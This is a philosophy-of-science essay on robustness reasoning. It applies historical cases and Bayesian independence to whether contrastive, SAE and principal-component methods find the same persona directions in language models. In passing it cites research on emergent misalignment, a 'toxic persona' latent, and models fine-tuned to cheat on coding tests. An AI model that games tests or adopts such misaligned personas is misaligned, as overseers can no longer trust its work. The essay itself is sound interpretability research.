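N = RTt / (3πηrs²)

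Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, gives all thirteen results, which lie between 60 and 75 in units of 10²². The table shows seven of them.

| Phenomenon | *N* (in units of 10²²) |
|---|---|
| **Viscosity of gases** | 62 |
| **Concentration of grains at different heights** | 68.3 |
| **Displacement of grains** | 68.8 |
| **Rotation of grains** | 65 |
| **Scattering of light by a fluid near its critical point** | 75 |
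| **Spectrum of heat radiation** | 64 |
| **Helium produced by radium** | 64 |

The modern value is 60.2. If the methods were unrelated, their results could have differed by many powers of ten, so agreement within 25 percent is impressive. However, the errors do not look fully independent, because the Brownian results are all 8 to 15 percent too high. Both formulas above depend on the radius of the grains, since *m* depends on its cube, so an underestimate of the radius would raise both results. Four figures from Brownian motion are therefore weaker evidence than four figures from unrelated phenomena.

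The methods also relied on some of the same theory. Perrin said in his Nobel lecture that he based his research on Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas under the same conditions contain equal numbers of molecules. In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, van Fraassen (2008) points out that Perrin also assumed that a visible grain has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule, and mostly worked with models in which molecules are perfect spheres.

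The philosopher Wesley Salmon interpreted the agreement as evidence of a common cause. In general, if two kinds of event *A* and *B* occur together more often than chance predicts and neither causes the other, one should look for an earlier cause *C* that makes the connection disappear:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Two actors may fall ill on the same evening because they ate the same spoiled food. *Why Ask, "Why?"* (Salmon, 1978) defends the search for such shared causes as part of scientific explanation. Applied to Perrin, the argument is that molecules explain why such different experiments gave nearly the same number. If there were no molecules, the experiments would be unrelated and their agreement would be an astonishing coincidence.

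Hacking's biologists could compare two photographs side by side, but comparing measurements of radium with measurements of drifting grains requires a theory that turns each into a value of *N*. Mayo (1986) makes a related point against the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who thought that Perrin's argument established a cause without establishing a theory. Mayo agrees that the experiments support a causal inference, but argues that making it requires also inferring some laws about how the cause produces its effects.

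According to van Fraassen, Perrin's achievement was to complete the "empirical grounding" of the theory of gases, not to prove that molecules exist. The problem, on this account, was that the theory contained quantities physicists had long been unable to measure, such as the mass and number of molecules. Empirical grounding, which van Fraassen thinks a good empirical theory must have, requires that measurements, interpreted with the theory's help, can fix the value of every significant quantity, and that different measurements give the same value. Near the end of a 1910 monograph, Perrin showed how to eliminate any reference to molecules. If one experiment gives *N* as a function *f* of some observable quantities and another gives it as a function *g* of others, then *f* = *g* relates only observable quantities.

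Van Fraassen's own historical account suggests that the shared theory didn't produce the agreement by itself, because the same theory had often failed to produce agreement before. In the 1820s, Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and got inconsistent atomic weights. Later in the century, the simplest model of a gas predicted a ratio of 1.67 between two of its specific heats, but experiments gave about 1.4. Van Fraassen also accepts that Perrin's measurements could have disagreed. He and Salmon can therefore both treat the agreement as a real success, while differing over whether it calls for belief in molecules or only for confidence in the theory as a guide to further research. Perrin's case is strong evidence that the agreement wasn't an accident of measurement, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

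### Mesosomes

From the 1950s onwards, microbiologists using electron microscopes repeatedly saw pouches of folded membrane inside bacteria. They called these pouches mesosomes and proposed functions for them, such as a role in cell division. Electron microscopes of the period could not show living bacteria, so researchers usually preserved the cells with a chemical fixative, dried them, embedded them in resin and cut them into thin slices. By the early 1980s, most microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artifacts of this preparation.

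Rasmussen (1993), in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes*, uses mesosomes to argue against robustness. Several preparation methods had shown mesosomes, so researchers who trusted agreement between methods would have believed in something that did not exist. Jacob Stegenga, in a chapter of Soler, Trizio and colleagues' *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012), concludes more modestly that robustness is fallible because it can support a false conclusion.

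Culp (1994) replies in *Defending Robustness* that Rasmussen did not weigh all the data. The techniques that showed mesosomes depended on similar treatment of the cells. The evidence against mesosomes came from a more varied set of techniques, including freezing the cells quickly without first fixing them. Culp argues that the data against mesosomes were better supported, so robustness led microbiologists to the right answer once they had enough evidence.

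Hudson (1999) rejects both readings in *Mesosomes*. According to Hudson, microbiologists argued that a particular procedure was reliable, observed what it showed, and accepted the result. They did not compare how many independent techniques supported each side. If quick freezing preserves a cell's structure better than chemical fixation, pictures of quickly frozen cells deserve more trust, even if many other techniques show something else.

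Hudson's account explains why one good experiment can outweigh several poor ones, which a simple count of methods cannot. But researchers still need a reason to think a procedure is reliable, and that reason often comes from other methods. Stegenga calls this security, a term from the philosopher Kent Staley. One kind of evidence supports the hypothesis, and another supports an assumption that the first relies on. For instance, a chemical test might show that freezing leaves membranes intact. This would make pictures of frozen cells more trustworthy, even though the test doesn't examine mesosomes. On this view, Culp and Hudson describe two uses of independent evidence, and microbiologists could have relied on both.

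Culp's defence relies on hindsight. We can easily see that chemical fixation was the shared feature that mattered because we now know that mesosomes were artifacts. A microbiologist in 1965 who had varied the species, the fixative and the resin could reasonably have thought the methods quite different. Researchers therefore need a way to decide, before they know whether a result is real, which differences between methods matter.

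### Separate assumptions

Wimsatt and Culp look for methods that depend on different assumptions. This standard is attractive because researchers can check it by listing each method's assumptions. The electron and fluorescence microscopes do well by this standard because their images come from different physical processes.

Culp asks for methods that rest on different theories, but Stegenga thinks theories are too coarse a unit for telling methods apart. Medical researchers treat a randomized trial and a case-control study as different kinds of evidence, although the two need not depend on different theories. Requiring methods to share no assumptions would be too strict, because any two methods that test the same hypothesis probably share some. Requiring only one different assumption would be too lenient, because even the same experiment on two different days involves slightly different assumptions.

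Stegenga's best candidate is to consider only the assumptions that researchers have reason to doubt. A randomized trial compares its groups fairly but may involve unusual patients, so the doubtful assumption is that its result applies to other people. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Its participants may be more typical, but the doubtful assumption is that the researchers selected the two groups without bias. If both find the same effect, a single mistake is unlikely to explain both findings. Stegenga sees no general rule for identifying the doubtful assumptions and thinks researchers must do it case by case.

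A list of assumptions can also miss connections in how researchers developed the methods. Stegenga cites William Bechtel's observation that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one, adjusting it until it gives the expected results. The two techniques may then agree even if they work on different principles.

### Probabilistic independence

Bayesian philosophers, who represent evidence as changes in probability, define independence through the results instead of the assumptions. Let *H* be the hypothesis and let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be results from two methods. The results are independent given the hypothesis if

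P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and if the same equation holds when *H* is false. The results should not be independent outright. If both methods detect the same thing, a positive result from one makes a positive result from the other more likely. The condition is that nothing except the truth or falsity of *H* connects them.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports *H*. It is the probability of the result if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. When both equations hold, the likelihood ratio for two results together is the product of their separate ratios, so agreement can build up support quickly.

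Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, found that varied evidence is not always stronger. In their model, an instrument has a probability *r* of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it gives positive results at random with probability *a*, whether or not *H* is true. The likelihood ratios for two positive results are

two instruments: [(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)]²

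one instrument used twice: (r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²)

With *r* and *a* both at 0.2, two instruments give a ratio of 5.1, and one instrument used twice gives 7.3. Repetition gives the higher ratio because an instrument that produces positives at random rarely produces two in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument is reliable. In this model, repetition is better whenever an instrument would give a positive result less than half the time even if *H* were true.

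This result does not hold for systematic errors. If an unreliable instrument makes the same mistake every time, as a fixative might, a second positive result from it adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 2.3, its value after one result. How useful repetition is compared with variety therefore depends on whether errors are random or systematic, which the definition of independence does not specify.

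In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) argue that methods can use different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be probabilistically independent. Together, results from physically separate methods can even support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone, for instance when the combination fits a rival explanation better. They use diagrams of probabilistic dependence to show which connections between methods undermine a robustness argument.

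The probabilistic account states most exactly what the argument from coincidence needs, and it shows why shared artifacts weaken that argument so much. If mesosomes are not real, finding them with one fixative makes it more likely that fixatives create them, and so more likely that a second fixative will show them too. The two results are therefore not independent when *H* is false, and their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied. To apply the definition, though, researchers need to know how likely each method is to go wrong and how often the methods go wrong together, which they seldom know for a new technique.

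### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new method's agreement with earlier ones supports a hypothesis when it counts against a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. This requires the hypothesis to predict that the new method will give the same result, and the rival to predict that it will not. The methods can otherwise be alike.

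For example, the botanist Robert Brown first saw Brownian motion in particles from pollen, so the cause could have been living matter moving by itself. Testing pollen from ten more species would not have ruled this out. Brown ruled it out when he saw the same motion in powdered minerals, even though he was still looking at particles in water through a microscope. For the same reason, quick freezing was a good test of whether chemical fixation created mesosomes, while a new fixative was a poor one.

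Schupbach's account gives researchers more guidance than the other two because they can use it to choose which method to try next. It also explains why some shared assumptions are harmless. If nobody has reason to think that the water causes the motion, researchers gain little by replacing it.

The account is weaker when researchers have not thought of the right rival explanation. Microbiologists could have ruled out every explanation on their list and still been wrong if the list omitted damage from fixation. Methods that differ in many ways offer some protection because they may rule out a rival that nobody has named, so separate assumptions are valuable even when they don't address a known doubt. When a rival is ruled out, how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis depends on how plausible that rival was and how many others remain.

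### Models that share an assumption

The biologist Richard Levins applied robustness to mathematical models. Every model of a population makes false simplifications, but Levins argued that if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those simplifications.

Orzack and Sober (1993) object in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that the models may agree because of something they have in common. If researchers know that at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must also be true. But if all the models could be false, their agreement may only reflect a shared false assumption, and adding more models with the same assumption would not help.

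Wimsatt had already described a case of this kind. In the 1970s, biologists had twelve mathematical models of group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups instead of individuals). Nearly all the models implied that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it in populations of flour beetles and found that it could overpower individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he examined the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that were common among them. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five. Each assumption independently weakened group selection. One, for example, was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how many new groups they produce, although differences in reproduction influence selection much more.

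Some of the biologists who built the models were sympathetic to group selection, so shared prejudice against it cannot be the whole explanation. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. The models were not independent, even though they came from different biologists with different equations and opinions, and only an experiment outside the family of models exposed the problem.

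Orzack and Sober's objection applies most directly to models, because a model's result follows from its assumptions. Measurements also depend on assumptions, but their results can contradict those assumptions, as Dumas's did when he weighed his vapours. A shared assumption is therefore more dangerous when it can produce agreement regardless of the data.

### When methods disagree

All these accounts begin with methods that agree, but Stegenga thinks disagreement is more common. Historians and philosophers tend to study successes such as Perrin's, where the evidence eventually agreed. Stegenga's counterexample is a dispute over whether influenza spreads through the air over long distances or only through close contact.

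Clinicians mostly thought that influenza spread through close contact, because outbreaks rarely had the scattered pattern of airborne diseases and because nurses and doctors seldom caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Many virologists and occupational health experts thought airborne spread was possible, pointing to an outbreak on a grounded aircraft, mathematical models of sneezes, and experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters. Animal experiments gave mixed results. Researchers used many different methods, and this variety was part of the problem.

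Stegenga distinguishes two difficulties in such cases. The evidence may be inconsistent, with one method supporting the hypothesis and another contradicting it. It may also be incongruous, with results so different in kind that researchers need further assumptions to compare them. For example, the number of virus particles in a sneeze and the seating plan of an aircraft have no common unit in which to measure their bearing on the hypothesis. To combine them, researchers would have to judge each method's quality, its relevance to the hypothesis, the size of the effect it finds, and how far the methods agree. There is no accepted general procedure for this, and many scientific disputes are partly about how to do it.

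The objection limits how often researchers can use a robustness argument, but it does not show that the argument is bad when its premises hold. Stegenga accepts this. A more serious risk is that researchers will report only the methods that agree. The argument from coincidence then loses its force, because with enough methods, some will agree by chance.

Disagreement can also be informative. Wimsatt points out that if two instruments measure the same object, any difference between their results must come from the instruments or from how they interact with the object. Researchers can use that difference to find an instrument's biases, as microbiologists did when fixed and frozen bacteria looked different.

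For traits, however, researchers can't assume that there is a single object to measure. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two methods disagree about a trait. Both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may be a set of tendencies that each appear only under a particular kind of test. In the third case, better methods would not make the results agree, and researchers would need to revise their idea of the trait.

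## Testing whether the three methods are independent

The three methods for finding persona directions use different calculations, but mostly on similar data from the same network. By Schupbach's standard, their agreement supports the claim that a persona direction is real only if some rival explanation would have made agreement unlikely. What each pair of methods has in common determines which rival explanations their agreement counts against.

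### Shared assumptions

The table lists possible sources of error and shows where each one enters.

| Possible source of error | Contrastive direction | SAE latent | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One network** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **One layer, often the middle one** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Assumption that traits are straight-line directions** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Prompts or examples written by a language model** | Yes | Only in selection | Yes |
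| **Judgements by a language model** | In filtering responses | In selection | In filtering responses |
| **Averaging over response tokens** | Usually | Only in selection | Yes |
| **Selection by steering effect** | Sometimes, for the layer | Usually, for the latents | No |

Separate studies can even use the same model as the judge. Lu and colleagues and Moskvoretskii and colleagues both used GPT-4.1 mini. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) also used it in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, where they extracted contrastive directions for six occupations. One of these three researchers checked 50 pairs of answers near the judge's cut-off and agreed with its judgments on 77.6 percent. If GPT-4.1 mini tends to mistake theatrical writing for a well-played character, every direction built from responses it approved will include some theatricality.

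Researchers also usually compute contrastive directions and principal components from the same recordings, as Lu and colleagues, Mahadik and Skapars, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did. No published comparison of these two methods appears to use separate recordings for each.

The methods do differ in their use of labels, their training text, and whether they optimize for sparse reconstruction or large variance. An SAE learns its directions without persona prompts, so its agreement with another method is more informative, but disagreement is harder to interpret. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post on steering methods, cites a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on a chat model with pretraining text failed to find the model's refusal direction. An SAE could miss a persona in the same way if the persona rarely appears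 in its training text.

### Rival explanations

Each row of the next table lists a rival explanation for agreement and the pairs of methods that should disagree if it were true. Here, two methods agree if the cosine between their directions is well above chance.

| Rival explanation | Pairs that would disagree |
|---|---|
| **Prompt wording** | SAE with either other method; contrastive with PC only if their prompts were written separately |
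| **Writing style** | **None** |
| **A dominant direction of variance** | Probably SAE with either other method, if the latent is active in little text |
| **Choice of roles** | PC with SAE; PC with a contrastive direction that does not use the roles |
| **Selection of latents by outcome** | SAE with either other method, but in direction only, not in effect |
| **Straight-line assumption** | **None** |
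| **A peculiarity of one network** | **None** |

Prompt wording can affect a study's results as well as the direction it finds. In Noël's study of evaluation awareness, changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between a model's score and its size from +0.94 to −0.82. A contrastive direction and a principal component could share an effect of wording if one language model wrote the prompts for both. The prompts can't shape an SAE's decoder vectors, because SAE training ends before anyone uses the prompts. They can influence which latents researchers select, but choosing the best match from 2.1 million random latents would still give a cosine of only about 0.09. A much higher cosine between an SAE latent and a persona direction would therefore be good evidence against shared wording as the explanation.

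All three methods can pick up writing style. Style affects both contrastive directions and principal components because characters write differently from one another. An SAE could also learn a latent for the recognizable way villains talk in ordinary text. Malik and ElSherief interpret the first two principal components of their personas as behavioural constraint and identity, and the third as style, running from emoji to capital letters. This suggests that style can be separated from the rest, but they based the interpretation on which personas lay at each end of each component.

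A control within one method, such as Nadaf's use of identical responses, is more useful here than adding another method. Nadaf also set a limit of 0.30 in advance on the persona subspace's overlap with style and with topic, and both overlaps were below it (0.097 for topic).

The covariance formula shows how a single large difference can bring a contrastive direction and the first PC closer together. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found something similar in their role vectors for six occupations, where one shared direction accounted for between 36 and 84 percent of each vector's squared length. They ruled out answer length and their formatting instruction as explanations, and suggest comparing this direction with the Assistant Axis.

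The common direction raised the cosines between roles but did little to make the model play a particular role. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering with the whole role vector raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by 22.8 percentage points. Steering with only the role-specific part raised it by 16.9 points, and with only the common part by 4.4, although the two parts differed in size when added. Two methods could agree closely because both found the common part, while missing most of what distinguishes a cashier from a lawyer. A latent that is active in little text is less likely to lie along a direction that affects nearly every response, so a match with such a latent would be more specific.

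**Choice of roles.** The Assistant Axis and the first PC depend on the same list of roles, so their agreement cannot rule out that the list shaped both. A contrastive direction for a trait is a better comparison because it uses no roles. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant Axis with their 240 trait directions. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lay towards the Assistant, and "enigmatic" and "subversive" lay away from it. This makes it less likely that the axis reflects only the list of roles, but both sides of the comparison were contrastive directions, so it did not test the PC.

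Wang and colleagues kept the sparse-autoencoder latents that caused the most misalignment under steering. A contrastive "evil" direction that also causes misalignment will necessarily have a similar effect, but it may point in a different direction, because many directions can have the same effect. Cosine similarity is therefore the fairer test of agreement, provided that nobody used it to choose the latents, and the published values are low.

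All three methods represent a trait as a straight-line direction, whatever shape the trait has in the model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that makes a model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. If the model worked strictly with straight-line directions, adding a vector at greater strength would produce more of the same property, and adding two vectors together would produce both properties.

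Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, so they show that such directions exist, but not that persona directions are among them. Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE latents or differences between means as more natural than trained vectors, but accepts that the model may treat some directions linearly. Even if the three methods agree on a persona direction, researchers still need to check it by steering at many strengths and by adding it to a second trait's direction.

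### How much a second agreement adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly dependence weakens the argument. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model has one variable that all three methods detect, and let its prior probability be 0.5. Suppose a contrastive direction agrees first with a principal component and then with an SAE latent. Each agreement has a probability of 0.8 if *H* is true and 0.2 if it is false.

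Because the prior is 0.5, the probability of *H* after both agreements is

P(both | H) / [P(both | H) + P(both | not H)]

The answer depends on whether the first agreement makes the second more likely for reasons unrelated to *H*.

| Second agreement | P(both given *H*) | P(both given not *H*) | Probability of *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent of the first** | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.94 |
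| **Partly dependent** | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.84 |
| **Wholly dependent** | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the wholly dependent case, the second agreement is certain once the first has occurred, so the probability of *H* stays at 0.80. In the partly dependent case, the second agreement has a probability of 0.6 given the first if *H* is false, for instance because both directions reflect writing style, so it raises the probability of *H* only from 0.80 to 0.84. Five such agreements would add as much as one independent agreement.

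The first agreement may also be weaker evidence than these numbers imply. The choice of roles could make a contrastive direction and the first PC likely to agree even without a shared variable. If the probability of such agreement were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the first agreement would raise the probability of *H* only from 0.50 to 0.57.

The published evidence looks more like one agreement followed by a weak result, because the cosines with SAE latents are low. If the second comparison is independent and fails, the probability of *H* in the original example falls back to 0.50. That figure applies only if a low cosine counts as a clear failure, and a low cosine may only mean that the contrastive direction combines many latents.

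### The missing study

No published study appears to compare all three methods on several traits in one model. It would be feasible with an openly available model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for researchers to train several SAEs on it. The main requirements are:

1. Fix the layer before extracting anything, and don't choose it by steering effect.
2. Include at least four traits, two of them easily confused. Evil and impoliteness would be a good pair, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their directions changed in parallel during pretraining.
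3. Give each method its own material. Different people should write the contrastive prompts and the role prompts, and the questions should not overlap. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, so ten per trait would be a reasonable start.
4. Train at least five SAEs with different seeds, some on ordinary text and some on conversations. Choose latents by the texts that activate them, without looking at cosines or steering effects, and keep only those that recur across seeds.
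5. Compute the principal components separately on two halves of the role list. Use judges' ratings of the roles to match each trait to a component, then test the match on a third set of roles.
6. Add contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, as if they were further traits. Repeat the contrastive extraction with shuffled labels, and again with identical responses under different descriptions of the writer.
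7. Set the thresholds before computing any cosine between methods. Steering comes last, with both signs and several strengths.

Sun and colleagues recommend comparing personas within a subspace relevant to the task, so the study could also measure how much of each direction lies in the space spanned by another method's directions for the same trait.

The results would form a matrix like Campbell and Fiske's. The two tables below contain invented cosines for two traits, with the same-trait values in bold. Each SAE direction is the average decoder vector of the latents chosen for the trait. This pattern would pass:

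| | SAE: evil | SAE: sycophancy | PC: evil | PC: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrastive: evil** | **0.48** | 0.09 | **0.52** | 0.11 |
| **Contrastive: sycophancy** | 0.07 | **0.46** | 0.08 | **0.50** |
| **SAE: evil** | | | **0.39** | 0.06 |
| **SAE: sycophancy** | | | 0.05 | **0.37** |

This pattern would fail:

| | SAE: evil | SAE: sycophancy | PC: evil | PC: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
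| **Contrastive: evil** | **0.48** | 0.45 | **0.50** | 0.47 |
| **Contrastive: sycophancy** | 0.46 | **0.47** | 0.46 | **0.49** |
| **SAE: evil** | | | **0.37** | 0.35 |
| **SAE: sycophancy** | | | 0.36 | **0.38** |

In both tables, the cosine between two methods' directions for the same trait averages about 0.45, far above what random directions would give. But in the failing pattern, one method's evil direction is almost as similar to another method's sycophancy direction as it is to that method's evil direction. In that case, the methods have found something the two traits share, perhaps the difference between playing a character and being the Assistant.

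A reasonable threshold would require each same-trait cosine to be at least twice every different-trait cosine in its row and column, and to exceed the cosines from shuffled labels. Nadaf similarly required in advance that persona subspaces from different subject areas overlap at least twice as much as the persona and style cores do. Campbell and Fiske's comparison with different traits measured by the same method would still work for contrastive directions and SAEs, but not for PCA, because its components are always perpendicular.

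The nearly equal matches with a toxic and a refusal persona in *Delta-Crosscoder* may be a small real example of the failing pattern.

The closest existing study is by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, who cite Campbell and Fiske and tested whether role vectors differ from their neighbours. They used two models and only the contrastive method, subtracting the default activation on each question from the activation under a role prompt. They extracted each role's vector 30 times, and at the settings where sampling varied the answers, repeated extractions of the same role had average cosine similarities of at least 0.898.

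They also built each role's vector once from 15 questions about its own field and once from 75 questions about other fields. At the sampling temperature they report in most detail, the two vectors for the same role had a mean cosine of 0.79 in Qwen, compared with 0.37 for vectors of different roles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55. This is the pattern that would pass the test, but across question sets rather than methods. The 0.37 in Qwen is about 22 standard deviations above the average for random directions in its 3,584 dimensions, so a cosine can be far above chance even when the two vectors represent different occupations.

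Directions that pass such a test may still have little effect on behaviour. Llama's role vectors were stable and distinct, but steering with them raised the success rate by only 7.0 points at one temperature and had no clear effect at the other two. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could not establish why.

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test closer to Campbell and Fiske's condition that traits should relate to one another in the same pattern. The researchers steered a Llama model along directions for questionnaire scales and recorded how its answers changed on 16 scales. They compared the pattern of changes with the correlations between those scales in people. Directions fitted by regression weakly reproduced the human pattern (*r* = 0.28, *p* = 0.009). In a separate run with nine contrastive directions, the match was not statistically significant (*r*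 = 0.14, *p* = 0.216). The two runs covered different numbers of scales, so the difference in their results may not come from the method.

Benchmarks such as *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compare a wide range of methods, including SAEs and supervised steering vectors, by how well each steers a model or detects a concept. Two methods can score equally well even if their directions are quite different.

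### Other networks

Researchers can test whether a result is peculiar to one network by repeating the comparison in a second. They cannot compute a cosine between directions from different networks, but they can compute the matrix of cosines within each network and compare the two matrices. If the methods agree on evil and separate it from sycophancy in the first network, they should do so in the second.

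Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their work on contrastive directions in two models, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, which have different training data and tokenizers. In Olmo, they could extract persona directions after 0.22 percent of pretraining. These early directions still steered the post-trained model, so post-training cannot have created them. The results for Apertus were broadly similar, except that directions for evil extracted during much of its pretraining barely affected the post-trained model. Different networks are not fully independent either, because most learn from overlapping web text and researchers usually test them with the same prompts.

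### Individual neurons

Another method is to take directions from the model's own neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by how active the neuron is. This vector is a direction in activation space that the model learned during training, so researchers can obtain it without choosing prompts, labeling responses or training a dictionary.

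Interpretability researchers largely gave up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several results from 2026 challenge that view. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that, counting positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen 3 32B have one main job and about another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

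Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer Qwen model and found that most neurons have a single dominant role, although some have several. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAEs.

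What a neuron adds matters more for comparing directions than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" in texts that look unrelated, some about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers could compare it with persona directions from a later layer.

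Neurons also allow an exact breakdown of a contrastive direction. In models such as Llama and Qwen, an activation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that attention heads and neurons have added since. If *wₙ* is the vector that neuron *n* adds, and *āₙ*⁺ and *āₙ*⁻ are its average activity in responses with and without the trait, then

v = Σ (āₙ⁺ − āₙ⁻) wₙ + (difference from attention heads) + (difference from starting vectors)

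The sum covers all neurons up to the chosen layer and, unlike the corresponding formula for an SAE, leaves no part of the activation unexplained. Researchers could rank the neurons by their contribution to an "evil" direction and check whether the largest contributors were ones they had already linked to malice. No single neuron is likely to match the direction closely. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a persona is likely to be spread across at least as many.

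There is already some evidence that neurons are useful for this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of emergently misaligned models with those of their base versions, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. This comparison doesn't rely on persona prompts or an SAE, and it supports the idea that emergent misalignment draws on something already in the model.

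Steering with single neurons is weaker evidence. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, records Qwen 3 8B's answers to "Who are you?" with each of the model's 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical activation size, and the catalogue uses only that one question. Because so many neurons can change the model's stated identity, finding one that does is weak evidence of how the model normally represents characters. Pushing equally hard along random directions would show how much of the effect depends on pushing neurons in particular.

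Neurons are also less independent of SAEs than of the other methods. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), summarizing Cammarata's essay, reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. If a persona latent copied a neuron, that would show that the SAE had not invented the direction, but the latent and the neuron should count as one piece of evidence for the persona. A match between neurons and a contrastive direction would be stronger evidence, because the vector a neuron adds doesn't depend on the prompts or the judge. Both would still come from the same network, and researchers would need to rule out style separately, because a neuron can add either a villain's vocabulary or a villain's intentions.

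## What kind of reality agreement could establish

If independent methods agreed on a persona direction, researchers would have good reason to think they had found something real. It might be a variable inside the model, a regularity in its behaviour or a set of relations between characters. Philosophers disagree about which of these count as real, and they ask for different evidence.

### Agreement as a reason for belief

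Eronen (2015), in *Robustness and Reality*, separates what it means for a thing to be real from what scientists have good reason to believe is real, and uses robustness only to judge the second. Something is robust for a scientific community at a given time to the extent that its members can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it to explain other things, in a variety of independent ways. The more robust it is, the more reason they have to believe it is real, but more evidence doesn't make the thing itself more real.

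Eronen gives an example from vision research. In 1969, the neuroscientists Horace Barlow and William Levick reported unusual cells in the cat's retina whose activity rose steadily with brightness. They had positively identified only three among hundreds of cells, all with the same method, and thought it risky to treat them as a distinct type. Decades later, other researchers used several independent techniques to find what were very likely the same cells. The cells had existed all along, but in 1969 nobody had enough evidence to believe in them. The "toxic persona" latent is in a similar position to those cells in 1969, since it comes from a single SAE.

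Eronen thinks that a new type of access usually adds more than another method of the same type. For a persona direction, successful steering or an explanation of emergent misalignment could add more than a third detection method, provided that these kinds of evidence don't share a doubtful assumption. Robustness is only one source of justification, so disagreement among the three methods would not show that personas are unreal.

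### Useful tools

An instrumentalist treats a persona direction as a tool for predicting or controlling the model's behaviour and asks only whether it works. Paulo and Belrose take roughly this view of SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, so Paulo and Belrose describe the set an SAE finds as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not as a complete list of the features the model uses. They see feature discovery as a search for useful categories, which researchers can always divide further. On this view, whether a model has one toxic persona or six narrower ones depends on what the researcher wants to do.

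An instrumentalist judges a persona direction by its success at a task, such as blocking role-play attacks, so cosines between directions from different methods hardly matter. But a direction that has stopped every known attack might still fail on a new kind, and past successes are a better guide to new cases if something in the model explains them.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a realist reply. It acknowledges that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is a real entity in a network, and relies instead on the "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. For persona directions, this argument is weak when steering is the only success, because many different directions can steer a model equally well. It is stronger when a direction chosen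 for one purpose also works for another. For example, Wang and colleagues chose the toxic persona latent using models trained on bad advice, and its activity also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tests.

### Patterns that compress and predict

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a milder realism, mainly about beliefs. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points, not pieces of matter, but which physicists have good reason to take seriously. He contrasts these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is defined just as precisely, but no science needs it. A contrastive direction can also be well defined but useless, such as the difference between the average activations for prompts written on Tuesdays and those written on Wednesdays.

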